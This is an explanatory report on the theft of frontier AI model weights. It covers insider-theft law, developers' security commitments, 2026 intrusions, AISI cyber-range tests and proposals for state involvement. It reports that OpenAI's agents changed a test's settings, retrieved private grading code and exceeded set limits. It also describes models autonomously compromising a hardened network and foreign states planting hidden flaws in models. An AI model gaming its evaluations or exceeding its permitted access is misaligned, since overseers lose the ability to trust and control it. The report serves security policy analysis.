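The main obstacle is the "foreign power condition", which requires prosecutors to show that the employee acted for a foreign power and knew or should have known this, or that he intended to benefit one. Section 2 would not apply if he meant to sell the weights to a private company with no link to a state. Prosecutors also need the Attorney General's consent.

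English law has no general offence of stealing a trade secret. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, the court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. Prosecutors would instead use the Computer Misuse Act, which treats copying data as a form of access. An employee allowed only to read the weights on a secure server could therefore commit an offence by copying them elsewhere, although the defence would argue that the company's rules were unclear. American hacking law is narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break it merely by misusing data they are entitled to access.

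The two-year maximum is short for a theft of this size. It rises to five years if the employee gained access to commit another serious offence. Fraud by abuse of position may fit better, because it has a ten-year maximum and covers employees who dishonestly abuse a job in which they should protect their employer's financial interests. A proposed clause in the cyber bill, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would require ministers to review within a year whether to amend the Computer Misuse Act, but it concerns the security of essential services rather than trade secrets.

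### The European Union

The EU has no trade secret offence of its own. Its 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives owners civil remedies, such as court orders to stop using a secret or destroy copies, and leaves punishment to the member states. Germany's law, for example, reserves its maximum sentence of five years in prison for cases such as commercial theft or use of the secret abroad.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make hacking a crime, but it lets them limit the offence of illegal access to people who get past a security measure. An insider with a valid login may not have done that.

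In this example, the EU's only connection to the theft is that the developer has customers there, so a European prosecutor would need another one, such as a server in Frankfurt that received the file. Under the civil rules, a court could still order a European company to stop running the stolen model if the company knew or should have known where it came from.

### Why a conviction does not bring the file back

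A court can imprison the employee and order him to hand over every copy, but it can't verify that he has done so, because a file doesn't show how many times it has been copied. If a foreign intelligence service has a copy, British and American courts can't force it to give the copy up. Neither country has an extradition treaty with China.

Criminal cases are also slow compared with progress in AI. More than three and a half years passed between Ding's first upload and the verdict. A frontier model stolen at the start of that period would probably be weaker than freely available models by the end.

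The threat of prison may deter an engineer with a career and a family in London, but it does less to deter the state that recruits him, because that state can offer him a new life elsewhere and loses little if he goes to prison.

The best chance of containing the theft is in the first few hours. The file may still be on the server the employee sent it to, and the company that runs the server may be able to freeze his account before he moves the weights again. English courts can issue a search order without warning the suspect, and American courts can order a similar seizure in extraordinary cases. All of this depends on the host cooperating and on someone discovering the theft quickly. The copying took 19 minutes, and the developer's security team noticed it almost ten hours later.

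## How well weights are protected in practice

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed-weight model, but no developer has published proof that it could stop a determined state. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest practice network, typically for a few hundred dollars or less. That result makes the security promises companies made in 2025 look weaker. There is little evidence so far that any government rule has changed how companies guard their weights.

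### Which attackers developers plan for

Anthropic has made some of the most specific public promises. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, sets standards that become stricter as models become more capable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company first applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

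About a week before that release, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can ask for more access. The standard therefore left out many of the employees best placed to copy the weights. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 fell short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

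Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's security must now protect against insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and aim for SL4. This recommendation is not a claim that Anthropic has reached that level. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), puts the industry recommendations in a separate section from the company's roadmap.

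Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its security plans. IFP pointed out in 2025 that the company planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates, for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google's framework at the time recommended SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research, so the company was more worried about losing those.

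IFP also complained that OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures, even for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. OpenAI has since described more of what it does in *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains how the company prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The document discusses the dangers of malicious customers and of the model taking unauthorised actions, but it does not say which outside thieves the company's defences should stop.

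That omission matters because many of Astra's safeguards are software separate from the weights. This software checks users' requests and can halt suspicious activity, and a thief who took only the weights would not have it.

| Developer and date | Attackers named | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | Between SL2 and SL3 |
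| Anthropic, 2026 | Insiders added | SL4 recommended for the industry; no public proof of the level reached |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Those at the RAND level for each kind of risk | SL2 for mass-casualty risks; SL3 or SL4 for models that advance AI research |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Malicious customers and the model itself; no outside thief specified | None stated |

Outside checks are still limited. Anthropic's July policy sets out how it will choose external reviewers for its Risk Reports and what access they will get. These reports describe the overall danger from its models. According to Mowshowitz, the February version committed the company only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review. Reviewing these reports also does not test whether someone could steal the weights. Developers may well hire people to attempt this, but none appears to have published an independent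 finding that it meets a particular RAND level.

### What the intruders of 2026 reached

On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the prosecutors' account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), staff found the device plugged into the back of a television around 30 September, about two days after it was installed. Prosecutors say the engineer entered the room without authorization on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID.

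An OpenAI employee was arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or the theft of trade secrets. He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. Officials described an attempt to capture sensitive discussions about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

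A recorder threatens know-how rather than weights. Encrypted storage and limits on outgoing data would not stop it.

The second case was an attack by researchers. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported in October. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

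If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models held. A break-in like this one could still be the first stage of a theft, because salary records and staff messages could help a spy work out who has access to the weights and who might take a bribe.

In the third case, in July, the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents. According to the company, five agents ran commands on its research computers during a test, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Nothing published suggests that they took weights, but they got past limits the company had set, and RAND's higher security levels depend on such limits.

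### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Model weights have leaked in at least two confirmed cases. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral AI confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither model was the strongest of its day, and both developers had already given copies to outsiders.

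The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence of good security, because a developer may not notice a theft and seldom has to make one public. The Cipher Brief cites a 2023 incident in which an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designed its AI systems. The public learned of the intrusion a year later from The New York Times.

Spies may also have had little reason to steal model weights until recently. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited but were growing. He described many American developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. In 2025 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the most advanced American models "currently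 vulnerable to theft" by the Chinese Communist Party, but did not say that a theft had happened.

### A break-in for $168

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of them, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not leave a weak path for a model to find.

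On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

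Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, which may be the most important difference, because a real security team can cut off an intruder it notices. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, only one percentage point more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

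Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result if Irregular's targets were harder than Zero Energy, which AISI describes as more secure than its earlier ranges but does not call impregnable. Neither organisation tested Astra on a frontier developer's network, so the results do not show that it could steal its own weights.

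The UK's NCSC still took AISI's result seriously. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency wants companies to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

A week earlier, the NCSC had stressed that real attackers were still using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses, none of them "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Those attackers mostly had cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access, while AISI was testing what OpenAI's best models could do without restrictions. The gap between what the attackers had and what AISI tested will narrow as open models improve.

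### What cheap attacks do to older standards

RAND's levels depend partly on the attacker's budget. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the $10,000 limit for SL2 would pay for 59 attempts on a network like Zero Energy, and the $1 million limit for SL3 would pay for almost 6,000. Real attackers have other expenses, and they would need an equally capable model without safeguards. But work that once took a skilled team weeks could become cheap enough for a lone criminal.

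If a standard specifies the attacker's budget, companies have to improve their security as attacks get cheaper. With a fixed list of measures, a company can keep complying even as its protection gets worse. The glossary to the EU's Code of Practice describes outside attackers with up to €1 million, so signatories should now be planning for a more dangerous opponent than they were in 2025. Anthropic's promise about non-state attackers also becomes more demanding over time, because those attackers become more capable whenever a strong hacking model becomes freely available.

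Defences that depend on attackers not finding an obscure flaw will lose the most value, because an AI model can keep looking for as long as someone pays for it. A limit on outgoing data still works, provided the intruder cannot change it. Keeping fewer copies of the weights also helps against every attacker.

Defenders can use the same tools. At AISI's median cost, a developer could use a version of its model without safeguards to attack its own network every week for less than $10,000 a year. Fixing the weaknesses it finds is harder. IFP warned in 2025 that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to evaluate them, get approval and install them across the whole organisation.

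A theft would also make later thefts easier, because a frontier model is now one of the best hacking tools available. AISI had to ask OpenAI for a version of Astra without safeguards, but a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards themselves. Protecting weights is therefore more important now than when RAND wrote its report.

### Has any rule raised protection?

No published study appears to show that a government rule has made frontier weights harder to steal. The rules may still be working, but this is hard to judge because most are new and nobody outside the companies has a reliable record of how well the companies guarded their weights before the rules took effect.

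The clearest change that a developer attributes to law is that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, as California's SB 53 required. However, Anthropic had already announced the main protections in it. The EU's Code of Practice may have had more effect, but the evidence would be in the companies' Model Reports, of which the public sees at most a summary.

Several practical improvements came from the companies' own policies or from fear of attack:

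- **Anthropic's ASL-3 controls.** Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 under its own policy, in anticipation of more capable models.
- **OpenAI's pause.** After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August only after new security requirements were in place.
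- **Recruitment.** Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from the intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that studies state espionage, told reporters that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

The dates make it hard to separate the two causes completely. Anthropic introduced its controls two months after a draft of the Code that would have required SL3, and three months before the EU's security duty began to apply. It may have wanted to be ready for the law as well as for its next model. OpenAI had signed the Code a year before its pause and knew that the AI Office was about to gain the power to fine it. Both companies described their decisions in terms of their own frameworks, but that does not rule out the law as a further motive.

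Voluntary policies also have a weakness, illustrated by Anthropic's footnote: a company can change them without a regulator's approval. Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders days before it had to keep it, though it published the change and later moved in the other direction. A legal minimum would have prevented the first change or made it irrelevant.

Measuring a rule's effect would require the same facts from before and after it: how many people can copy the weights, how much data can leave, and how far hired attackers get. The AI Office could compare successive Model Reports and publish totals without naming companies. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may give outsiders their first regular evidence, but they will start too late to show what SB 53 changed. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting AI's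 high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence, and claims about security should be held to the same standard.

### Should the state take responsibility?

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in the online journal Just Security, that the US government should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility and "not a private business decision". They reason that a company cannot expel foreign spies or retaliate against the state that sent them, and that it bears only part of the damage from an attack. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war. The flaw does not affect the company's profits until the war starts, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for finding it.

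War on the Rocks (2025) points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A government that waits for a theft, or for a model that is obviously dangerous to lose, will start building too late.

Opponents reply that companies already have strong incentives to protect their most valuable property. Those incentives are strong for theft by a competitor, which would hurt a company directly, but weaker for the hidden flaw in IFP's example or for a criminal who uses a stolen model to attack hospitals.

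Cost is a more serious objection, since taxpayers would probably have to pay for much of any full-scale SL5 facility. Research would also slow down if engineers had to work on isolated networks. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a developer can tolerate some delay, but a permanent restriction would be far more disruptive. In response, IFP proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, starting with small pilot sites that run finished models.

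State control could drive away researchers too, since many of the best are foreign and could not get a security clearance. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American developers can keep recruiting abroad if they vet people by risk instead of excluding whole nationalities. RAND's limits on staff access make this easier, because only a few dozen people at a company may need the strictest checks.

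Officials disagree about how far the state should go. In *National cyber director*, Starks (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, who holds that post in the United States, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry. It is also unclear whether the state would protect weights better than companies do. Former officials told Congress in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). That is a reason for the agencies to do more, but also a reason not to entrust weights to them alone.

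The objections about secrecy and power are the strongest. A government that guards the most capable models can also decide who uses them. The US government showed how quickly it could act in June 2026, when its order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026) uses that episode in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* to argue for options between inaction and a shutdown. CSET supports government help with security but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. It also wants the public to know who can use AI for hacking or military strategy, because these abilities could help individuals gather power.

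These objections apply mainly to government ownership or control of the models, and much less to a government that specifies which attackers a company must stop, shares intelligence, vets a few key staff and tests the defences. The United States already does something similar with nuclear power. Private companies own most of its reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of armed attack that each plant must be able to repel, and stages mock assaults to check. Its rules do not require the owners to defend against an enemy state, which is the government's job.

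Under the same division, AI developers would be responsible for stopping criminals and insiders, roughly SL3, and governments would help them against foreign intelligence services. The boundary would be harder to draw than at a power station, because a stolen password looks the same whether a gang or a government is using it. As attacks become cheaper, gangs will also be able to do more of what only governments could do before.
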